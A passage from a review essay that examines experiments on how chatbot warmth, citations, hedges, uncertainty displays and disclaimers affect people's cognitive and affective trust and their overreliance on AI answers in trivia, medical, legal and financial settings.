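The strength of the warmth cues explains only part of this pattern. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The difference was about the same size in the Harborview study. In the emergency video, the difference in humanlikeness was only about 0.25 standard deviations, which could explain why Kellij and Kerstholt found no effect. The results of the two studies by Yazan and his co-authors differ for some other reason.

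Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters mainly when people are uncertain, and that participants had little reason to worry about a fictional budget. But the trivia questions had hardly higher stakes, at ten pence each. A more convincing explanation is that people who looked up the trivia questions often found contradictory sources, and a friendly manner might sway people when the evidence does not settle the matter. In Harborview, participants could look nothing up and had only the experts' opinion and the assistant's arguments to consider. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

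The outcomes also differ. Making a claim about ginger seem slightly more credible may be easier than reversing a yes-or-no decision. If so, Liao and Sundar's results could be right without meaning that more people would turn down chemotherapy.

The results of the trivia and Harborview studies may also differ by chance. Their plausible ranges for the effect of warmth overlap slightly when converted roughly to a common scale. A modest increase in acceptance would fit both, and the trivia study may have overestimated the effect.

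All of these comparisons probably understate how much tone can matter, because the neutral chatbots were already fairly warm. Participants in both studies by Yazan and his co-authors rated the neutral version above the midpoint for warmth (4.78 and 4.49 out of 7). A warm baseline is realistic, since commercial chatbots are usually friendly, but a curt chatbot might have produced a clearer contrast.

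### Whether praise and emojis can create a bond

There is little sign that the warm chatbots made people fond of them, so we can learn little about affective trust from these experiments. Warmth did not significantly raise emotional trust in the Harborview study, where half of the participants finished the survey in about 12 minutes. In *The Decision to Verify*, only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. Four of those seven counted it against the chatbot, including one who complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

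One reason to expect this is that McAllister found affective trust between managers went with frequent contact and personal help, and a chatbot that greets every question with "Amazing question!" offers neither. The sessions were also far shorter than the weeks that Webber's work teams needed to develop affective trust.

Affective trust formed quickly in Olekalns and Smith's negotiation experiment, which suggests the opposite. But the students were negotiating with other people, and no experiment here closely resembles Tom's evenings with his chatbot.

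The effect of warmth on agreement with wrong answers may therefore have nothing to do with affective trust. The statistical model in *The Decision to Verify* held participants' trust scores constant, so warmth did not work through trust as the study measured it. People may find it awkward to contradict a friendly chatbot, or an enthusiastic reply may sound more certain. Either could happen to Maria as easily as to Tom.

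A better test would give people a reason to become attached to the chatbot before it gives them wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues recommend that future studies express warmth through empathy and responsiveness instead of emojis. Researchers could also assign people to warm or neutral chatbots for several weeks, measure both kinds of trust, and only then introduce errors. Or they could give the same wrong answers to attached and unattached users with equal cognitive trust. If the attached users accepted more of those answers, that would be much stronger evidence that affective trust leads to overreliance.

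## Experiments on whether trust follows accuracy

Cognitive trust can correct itself only if the signs of competence people respond to are related to whether the answers are right. Researchers can test this by changing a sign, such as a citation or a confident opening, while keeping the accuracy of the answers the same. If trust changes, then cognitive trust can cause overreliance even when people feel no affection for the chatbot.

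### Citations

A citation is a good sign only if the source supports the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own. Depending on their group, participants saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some got citations from a web search on the answer, while others got random ones from searches for other people's questions. Each citation was a number in brackets, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over the number.

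Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant.

Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that even random citations raised trust. In their statistical model, relevant citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13, which could easily be chance. The model also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten, so all the results look more certain than they are.

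Participants could tell a random citation from a relevant one only by moving the mouse over it, and they did this for just 10% of the answers that had citations. Such rare checks can hardly explain the whole loss of 0.27. Part of it probably comes from differences between the people in the two groups, which could also explain part of the gain from relevant citations.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. Clickable sources led people to accept more of Theta's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Explanations led them to accept more of both, though they were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. Sources can therefore reduce overreliance, even if a bare citation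 number in brackets mainly makes an answer look well supported.

### Doubt and checking

Participants in the citation experiment trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. Ding and colleagues expected this because they see trust as the opposite of monitoring, an idea from the philosopher Annette Baier. On their account, people check an answer because they doubt it, but people might also lose trust because of what they find when they check.

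Some evidence favours the first explanation. Participants' trust in later answers did not change significantly after they checked a citation, even when the citation was random. Their trust would probably have fallen if checking had shaken their confidence in the chatbot. However, a glance at a web address may not reveal that a page is irrelevant, and with only 193 checked answers the researchers could have missed a modest fall.

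In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a compulsory verification button lowered trust, which suggests that checking can also cause doubt. Every claim in the experiment was false, so checking could reveal an error. The two results are compatible because doubt can prompt a check, and the outcome can then raise or lower trust.

People may also check citations for reasons unrelated to trust. In the group shown five citations, 59 of 101 people checked at least one, compared with 24 of 96 in the group shown one, although the two groups trusted the answers about equally. Five citations may look more interesting than one, or people may be more likely to move the mouse onto one by accident.

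### What the model's text conveys

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot's answer contains enough clues for a careful reader to spot mistakes without looking anything up. The study involved 301 participants and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o). Participants read a question and the model's answer, usually with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users do not normally see those probabilities.

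Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence, based on their internal probabilities, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities thus contained information about accuracy that the explanations did not convey to readers.

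Participants gave higher estimates that an answer was correct when its explanation was long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than when it was short (24 to 34 words), but the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who takes detail as a sign of competence will therefore trust a wrong answer more when it is long.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues selected similar numbers of questions at different levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 55% of the time. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. This objection does not apply to the 59% to 60% figures, which depend only on how participants ranked the answers.

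Wording strongly affected participants' estimates, which were lowest when an explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that people can use wording that reflects a model's confidence, but the result comes from a simulation based on existing responses. No participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence throughout.

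*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". This sensitivity to wording is useful only if the phrases accurately reflect how likely the answers are to be correct, and *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) still lists overconfidence as a measurable failure of language models in medicine.

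### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether expressions of doubt reduce overreliance on medical answers. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions. Three groups had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on four of the questions. One of these groups saw plain answers. In another, some answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". The third saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI answers.

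First-person hedges reduced participants' agreement with the search engine from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Participants without AI answers were the most accurate, at 74.2%, and nearly all of them searched the web.

Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so participants who became more cautious were responding to a cue that was unrelated to correctness. The table converts the researchers' accuracy estimates into overreliance and underreliance rates.

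| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group: answers without a hedge | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group: answers with a hedge | 52.0% | 16.9% |

In both groups, hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers by more than they increased rejection of right ones. This improved accuracy because the search engine was wrong half the time. On a more accurate system, random hedges could do more harm than good. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and each first-person hedge has the effect shown in the table. By this rough estimate, hedging every answer would prevent about eight mistaken acceptances (8.4% of 100) but cause 27 mistaken rejections (3% of 900). Hedging would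 still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Participants' beliefs about the search engine barely changed along with their behaviour. Their ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity averaged 3.90 out of 5 without hedges and 3.86 with first-person hedges, which was not a significant difference. But their confidence in its particular answers fell from 3.95 to 3.66, and their desire to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91. People can evidently doubt an answer without changing their opinion of the system that produced it, so a general score for cognitive trust may be a poor predictor of which answers they accept.

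### Showing where the doubt lies

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a later experiment that varied how finely the interface displayed a model's uncertainty. The 192 participants received eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, red shading on uncertain words, or a diagram with a score for each step in the argument. They could open the links in the answer and search the web.

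The shading increased agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram left agreement about the same but reduced checking. Participants who saw the diagram opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the groups.

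People can therefore use a display meant to encourage caution as a substitute for checking. One participant with the diagram saw no need to verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". But the diagram came from the same model as the answer, so looking at it may have felt like checking without providing any outside confirmation. Villavicencio and colleagues also deliberately kept confidence scores that were too high, as they often are in practice.

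This result does not fit the checking prediction well. In the main analysis, confidence in the model's answers did not differ significantly between the groups, so people with the diagram seem to have checked less without trusting more. In an exploratory analysis, they were somewhat more confident than the group without uncertainty information, so cognitive trust may have played a part. The shading result fits the prediction no better, since shading increased agreement without significantly changing confidence or checking.

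Participants in every group accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. Without uncertainty information, they accepted about 82% of the right answers and about half of the wrong ones. They seem to have told right answers from wrong ones better than Steyvers and colleagues' participants did, although the questions and measures differed. One likely reason is that they could look things up.

### Disclaimers

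A general disclaimer applies equally to every answer a chatbot gives, so it cannot help users decide which answers to reject, but it could still lower their trust overall. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a conversation in which a chatbot explained whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. Some participants first read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

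The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but the drop was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had received information on the data sources, but excluding them did not change the results much. Participants' trust was far more closely related to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to the notice.

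Participants who ignored the notice did not necessarily overrely on the chatbot, since the information about sunscreen was correct and nobody had to act on it. Many were already sceptical of chatbots, so the notice may have added little to what they knew. A warning about a particular claim might work better, as the hedges in the medical experiment did make people doubt particular answers.

In a follow-up with 1,059 adults, the way the text appeared had more effect than the disclaimer. Participants found the same information more credible, and its source more trustworthy and objective, when it unfolded gradually in a chat with typing indicators than when it appeared all at once under headings. The speed at which words appear is no evidence that they are true, so cognitive trust can respond to a chat's appearance as well as its content.

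### Trust after an error

Participants in these experiments largely had to judge the answers for themselves. Trust follows accuracy more closely when people learn immediately whether an answer was right. In January 2024, 199 Americans answered three obscure general-knowledge questions, each with a recommendation from an AI assistant. They gained five cents for each correct answer and lost five for each wrong one. The first recommendation was right for everyone, the second for only some, and the third for no one. Before learning each result, participants rated how reliable and trustworthy the assistant was, and they rated it again at the end.

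| When participants rated their trust | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Question 1, before learning the result | 5.01 |
| Question 2, before learning the result | 4.83 |
| Question 3, before learning the result | 4.43 |
| After learning the result of question 3 | 3.46 |

By the third question, people whose second recommendation had been wrong trusted the assistant less than those whose second had been right (4.20 versus 4.66). Trust fell most after everyone learned that the third recommendation was wrong. Cognitive trust can evidently respond to errors, although it had already fallen from 5.01 to 4.83 when participants had only been told that the assistant was right. Some may have found the second recommendation implausible.

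According to the persistence prediction, affective trust survives such news. Omodara's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, *Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search*, reports that empathy and personal content soften the effect of a financial chatbot's minor failures. In the experiment behind this claim, 104 people read six short exchanges with a banking chatbot, which answered correctly in three and incorrectly in three. Each answer was empathetic, personalised or neither.

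Wrong answers scored 3.12 for trust when they were empathetic and 2.90 when they were only personalised. Right answers with empathy scored 3.35, so an error lowered trust in empathetic answers by 0.23 points. These scores do not establish that empathy softened the effect of the error, because empathy may raise trust in right and wrong answers equally. For example, if right answers without empathy scored 3.13, an error would lower their trust score by the same 0.23 points.

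Higher trust after an error would still matter for overreliance, since the user may accept the next wrong answer. But it would not be persistence, which requires trust to fall less after the error. The experiment also compared separate exchanges instead of following one person's trust through a mistake, and participants read about someone else's banking. Omodara estimates that belief in the chatbot's benevolence explains 38% of the total effect on trust. This suggests that participants noticed that the chatbot seemed to care, but six scripted exchanges are unlikely to have made anyone feel cared for.

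Another of Omodara's experiments did expose participants to errors. Fifty-two people used a chatbot designed to make mistakes in tasks such as transferring money. Depending on the group, the chatbot then apologised, explained the error or offered compensation, and it worked perfectly from then on. Participants rated explanations as the most effective response, but trust afterwards did not differ significantly between the three groups. Some of the recovery in trust may have come from seeing the chatbot work without mistakes.

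Trust levelled off at about 3 out of 5 after repeated mistakes. Affection is unlikely to explain this apparent persistence, because the participants had only just met the chatbot. They may have settled on the middle of the scale, or reasonably thought that a chatbot with several faults could still do some tasks.

### Why rare errors are hard to learn from

Most of these experiments used systems that were wrong on about half the questions. People using a good chatbot have far fewer errors to learn from. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and each user checks ten answers well enough to catch any mistake, about 82% of users (0.98¹⁰) would find no mistakes.

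The table shows the same calculation for other levels of accuracy. The last column gives the number of answers a user must check to have at least a 95% chance of finding an error.

| Chatbot's accuracy | No error in 10 checks | No error in 50 checks | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Less than 0.1% | 14 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 149 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 598 |

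Ten correct answers are therefore weak evidence of high accuracy. If a user initially thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be 90% or 98% accurate, ten successful checks should raise the probability that it is 98% accurate to only about 70%. Maria has more evidence because she has checked dozens of answers. After 36 successful checks, she could be fairly sure that her chatbot was more than 90% accurate, if the questions she checked were like those she will ask next. She still could not tell whether it was 98% or 99.5% accurate.

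That difference can matter when the stakes are high. In the earlier example, a mistake about a tax return would cost Maria £400, and a check would cost her £6 in time. Checking saves her £8 on average if the chatbot is 98% accurate, which makes it worthwhile, but only £2 if it is 99.5% accurate. Her perfect record with the chatbot is consistent with either figure, so she could sensibly follow the evidence and still stop checking too soon.

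These figures are optimistic, because Maria may miss some errors when she checks and the errors may be concentrated in questions she has not checked. If she catches only half of the errors she encounters, she will need about twice as many checks to find one.

Tom rarely checks the chatbot's answers, so he may never learn of a mistake. His trust would then stay high whether or not affection protects it, and researchers who surveyed him over a year could wrongly conclude that he kept trusting the chatbot despite knowing about its mistakes.

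## Experiments on health, legal and financial decisions

In most of the experiments so far, a wrong answer cost participants a few pence or nothing. A wrong answer about warfarin could put Maria or Tom in hospital, so one might expect them to check it more carefully, because checking is worth more when an error would do more harm. Suppose Maria thinks the chatbot has a 1% chance of being wrong about her tax return. If the penalty is £400, checking saves her £4 on average, which is less than the £6 her time is worth. If the penalty is £4,000, checking saves her £40 on average, so she should look up the rule even though she trusts the chatbot just as much.

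High stakes could weaken the link between trust and overreliance. To test this, researchers would have to vary what people stand to lose while keeping the questions the same. In experiments on health, law and money, researchers have mostly asked participants to imagine that they are ill, in a dispute or choosing shares, and have usually paid them the same whatever they decided. Participants paid this way lose no money by deciding badly and gain none by checking, so they may check less than a real patient would. But they could also check more, because a real patient may be frightened, tired or in pain, and participants may take unusual care when they know that researchers will look at their answers.

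### Lay people and medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four doctors judged GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% of them as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In the main comparison, 96 adults each read ten questions with an answer from a doctor or from GPT-3, without learning which, and then imagined being the patient. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

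| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors' answers. None of the three intentions in the lower rows differed significantly between the kinds of answer, so Shekar and colleagues conclude that people trust inaccurate medical advice too much.

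This conclusion is a little stronger than the ratings support. The "low-accuracy" answers included some that three doctors had rated "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so following one would not always have been a mistake. The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison, because some were hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than GPT-3's. Still, participants hardly distinguished between GPT-3's better and worse answers, and their willingness to follow them differed by only 0.15 points.

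Participants said they would probably look for more information regardless of what they had read, but people may not do what they intend. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, only 19% of those who had used chatbots for health information said they had cross-checked it.

The experiment used one question about trustworthiness and did not separate cognitive from affective trust. Participants had little opportunity to form a bond because they read short answers from unnamed sources. In another experiment, 100 people were told, correctly or not, that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance. They trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the label made no detectable difference to their trust in the low-accuracy ones.

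### Correct advice that people do not use

People can make a bad decision after consulting a chatbot without having overrelied on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a persistent headache, and asked them to respond as though they had the problem themselves. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

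Given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. Participants using a model chose the right action in at most 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, while the models alone did so in 56.3%.

Much of the loss occurred before the models could give a useful answer. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time. In 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, 16 participants left important information out of their first message, and seven of those 16 added more later.

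In at least half of the cases where a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer contained no relevant condition. The models also made wrong suggestions, so this is not clear evidence of underreliance. They mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Someone who picks a wrong condition from a list that also contains the right one has accepted one part of the reply and rejected another. Neither the overreliance rate nor the underreliance rate describes this well, because both assume that a chatbot gives a single answer.

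Some of the models' advice was dangerous. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed the advice to lie down would be overrelying in the strict sense, but Bean and colleagues' averages combine such cases with cases where participants ignored good advice.

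Bean and colleagues asked participants afterwards how much they trusted language models in general and for medical purposes, but did not measure cognitive and affective trust separately. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which suggests cognitive trust based on tone. Another withheld a piece of information and used it to test the model's suggestions, which is careful but does not provide outside confirmation.

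These results also suggest a way affective trust could help. If users confide more in a chatbot they feel close to, Tom might mention a symptom that a more guarded user would leave out, and get better advice. This would not help someone who leaves out a symptom because they do not know it matters.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors should find it easier than patients to reject a wrong answer, because they know more. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations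 for three of the patients. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the error-free group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, first-choice accuracy in those cases was about 29 percentage points lower.

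This figure does not measure how many doctors accepted a wrong answer, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none. A doctor who ignored an incorrect recommendation but could not work out the diagnosis alone would also have lowered the group's score. The figure therefore combines the harm done by bad advice with the missed benefit of good advice.

Other research has compared doctors who receive wrong advice with doctors who receive none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy to well below its starting level. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

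Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger effect in an earlier experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
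|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to think it was more accurate than it was. It was right on 70% of the remaining 40 mammograms, and a system with that accuracy would have only about a 3% chance of being right ten times in a row. We cannot tell how much the early suggestions contributed to the radiologists' errors, because everyone saw the same ten.

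### Whether affective trust is needed to explain the doctors' errors

Affective trust is not needed to explain why accuracy fell. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors were randomly assigned to receive the errors, so those who were fond of ChatGPT should have been about equally common in both groups. Fondness might still have made some doctors easier to mislead, but the trial's reported outcomes cover diagnosis, not cognitive or affective trust. The radiologists had even less reason for affection, because their supposed AI product gave them a category on a scale rather than a conversation.

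*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely when doctors defer to AI advice. In the study, 46 doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first without help. They then saw the option chosen by CORA, a language-model system that offered no sympathy or small talk, along with the medical texts it cited, and could change their answer.

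The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a doctor had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, and in 17 of these the doctor switched to a wrong answer. Doctors switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one cited text supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they judged that none did.

This result fits cognitive trust better than affective trust, because people's affection for a system is unlikely to change from one question to the next, as their confidence in its answers can. Chanda and colleagues measured neither kind of trust, however. The result also resembles Kim and colleagues' finding that hedges changed people's confidence in particular answers but not their opinion of the system.

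However, the doctors judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer. Doctors who were already persuaded by the answer may have read the cited texts more generously. If so, the citations did not cause the change of mind. The researchers also did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, and the figure of 15 out of 23 is imprecise.

Like the uncertainty diagram, the citations could not replace an outside check, because CORA had chosen them and the researchers had asked the doctors not to consult anything else. Chanda and colleagues warn that a citation that is on topic but does not show that the answer is correct may be more dangerous than no citation.

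The doctors also rejected good advice. In 61 of the 171 cases where their own answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they did not adopt CORA's answer. The published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer, even though their overreliance rate would have been 100%. That policy would be risky in a clinic, because the researchers used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which was fewer than half of the original set.

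Doctors in other trials have had similar trouble using good advice. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

Some of the doctors' errors may not depend on cognitive trust either. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and people defer more when the output is harder to verify. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, perhaps because they could judge a mammogram well enough on their own. Someone who cannot may accept a suggestion even if they do not think highly of the system.

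People may also find it hard to tell whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had improved their answers. Doctors may have the same difficulty. In an experiment described by DHInsights, doctors failed to notice that a treatment was completely ineffective, although they could see that their patients had not healed. They also appeared no better than lay people at detecting an AI's classification errors.

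### Acting on legal advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared advice from ChatGPT-4o and from lawyers in 18 cases about traffic, planning and property law. One hundred UK residents each read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers. They rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each answer.

Participants who did not know who had written the advice gave ChatGPT's answers an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' answers 6.74. A second experiment with 78 people had a similar result (7.08 against 6.82). In the group that knew the source, the averages were 7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers, and the difference was not significant. Naming the source may therefore reduce the preference for ChatGPT, but the evidence is weak. Knowing the source did not make people reluctant to act on ChatGPT's advice.

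The ratings measure willingness to rely on a chatbot rather than overreliance, because they do not show how often the advice was wrong. One case illustrates how such willingness could lead to overreliance. A council had rejected someone's plan for a metal fence and insisted on timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council and consulting a professional. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless special restrictions apply, such as those in a conservation area. If no such restriction applied, someone who followed ChatGPT's advice would give up a fence they were allowed to build.

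In another case, a man received a ticket under what his child called the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name and explained what the law supposedly prohibited. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. A reader without legal training could easily find ChatGPT's answer more straightforward, because the lawyer's answer began by questioning the facts.

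Schneiders and colleagues did not measure cognitive or affective trust. Affection probably does not explain the preference for ChatGPT, since participants who did not know the source favoured it most clearly. They also cannot simply have mistaken ChatGPT for a lawyer, because 110 other people in a third experiment distinguished the two sources better than chance. By contrast, Shekar and colleagues' participants could not tell GPT-3's medical answers from doctors'.

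### A cheerful financial adviser

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) measured competence trust and emotional trust separately. Thirty-one people recruited at a university played imaginary investors whose preferences they learned from a short story. Each person talked to two versions of an adviser based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, one extroverted and agreeable and the other conscientious and reserved. With each adviser, participants discussed four companies and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest.

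A financial expert had already scored how well each company suited the investor. The first row of the table shows how closely participants' rankings matched the expert's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The other rows give ratings out of 7.

| | Conscientious adviser | Extroverted adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Willingness to use the adviser | 4.89 | 5.46 |
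| Competence trust | 5.96 | 6.08 |
| Emotional trust | 5.04 | 5.15 |
| Emotional trust, if both advisers understood the investor's preferences | 4.71 | 5.24 |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that participants trusted the extroverted adviser more although it gave worse advice, but the evidence is thin. Among all participants, only willingness to use the adviser differed significantly. Emotional trust differed significantly only in the last row, which, judging by the averages, covers 17 people. They compared the two advisers on seven ratings in two overlapping sets of participants, so one result with p = .034 could easily be due to chance. They also don't report a significance test for the difference in how well the rankings matched.

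Takayanagi and colleagues measured emotional trust with a single statement, "I feel content about relying on this advisor for my decisions", which they took from Komiak and Benbasat's research on shopping programs. As in that research, it may measure comfort rather than affection. The statement also mentions reliance, so someone could agree with it simply because they think the advisor is competent.

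Trust may not have caused the poorer choices, because the advisers differed in the content of their advice as well as their manner. The extroverted adviser tended to emphasize an investment's attractions and overlook serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one gave a more balanced picture. A participant could carefully weigh everything the extroverted adviser said and still choose badly. Further training similarly changed both manner and content when it made chatbots warmer but less accurate.

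In a companion study with 29 participants, a personalised adviser received a summary of the investor's preferences and a standard adviser did not. When the summary captured most of the preferences, participants' rankings matched the expert's much better than with the standard adviser (0.48 against 0.11). When it did not, the match was −0.23, meaning they tended to prefer unsuitable companies. On average, participants still felt the two advisers understood their needs about equally well (5.72 for the personalised adviser, 5.76 for the standard one).

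Competence trust was identical for the two advisers, at 5.69. This is understandable, because the statement was about whether the adviser knew a lot about the shares, and both advisers had the same information about the companies. They differed in what they knew about the investor. A measure of cognitive trust can miss the competence that matters for a particular decision, even if it accurately reflects what users believe.

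### When participants have something to lose

Participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' study could not lose money on the shares. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment that did use incentives, though it was not set in a particular field such as investment. People tended to follow AI advice even when it contradicted the information in front of them or their own judgement, which often left them and others worse off.

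This result gives reason to doubt that overreliance would disappear if participants had something to lose. It does not show whether they would have followed the advice more often with nothing at stake. It also concerns how readily people follow advice, and does not separate affection for the AI from belief in its competence.

The experiments on imagined decisions have another gap in common, which becomes clear when we compare what they measured.

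| | Could identify wrong advice? | What participants did | Trust measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Yes, roughly | Said what they would do | One rating of each answer |
| Bean and colleagues | Yes | Chose an action and named conditions | General and medical trust |
| Trial in Pakistan | Yes, planted errors | Diagnosed fictional patients | Neither kind reported |
| Chanda and colleagues | Yes | Kept or changed an answer | Neither kind |
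| Schneiders and colleagues | No | Said how confident they would be to act | Neither kind |
| Takayanagi and colleagues | No, only poor final rankings | Ranked shares | One statement for each kind |

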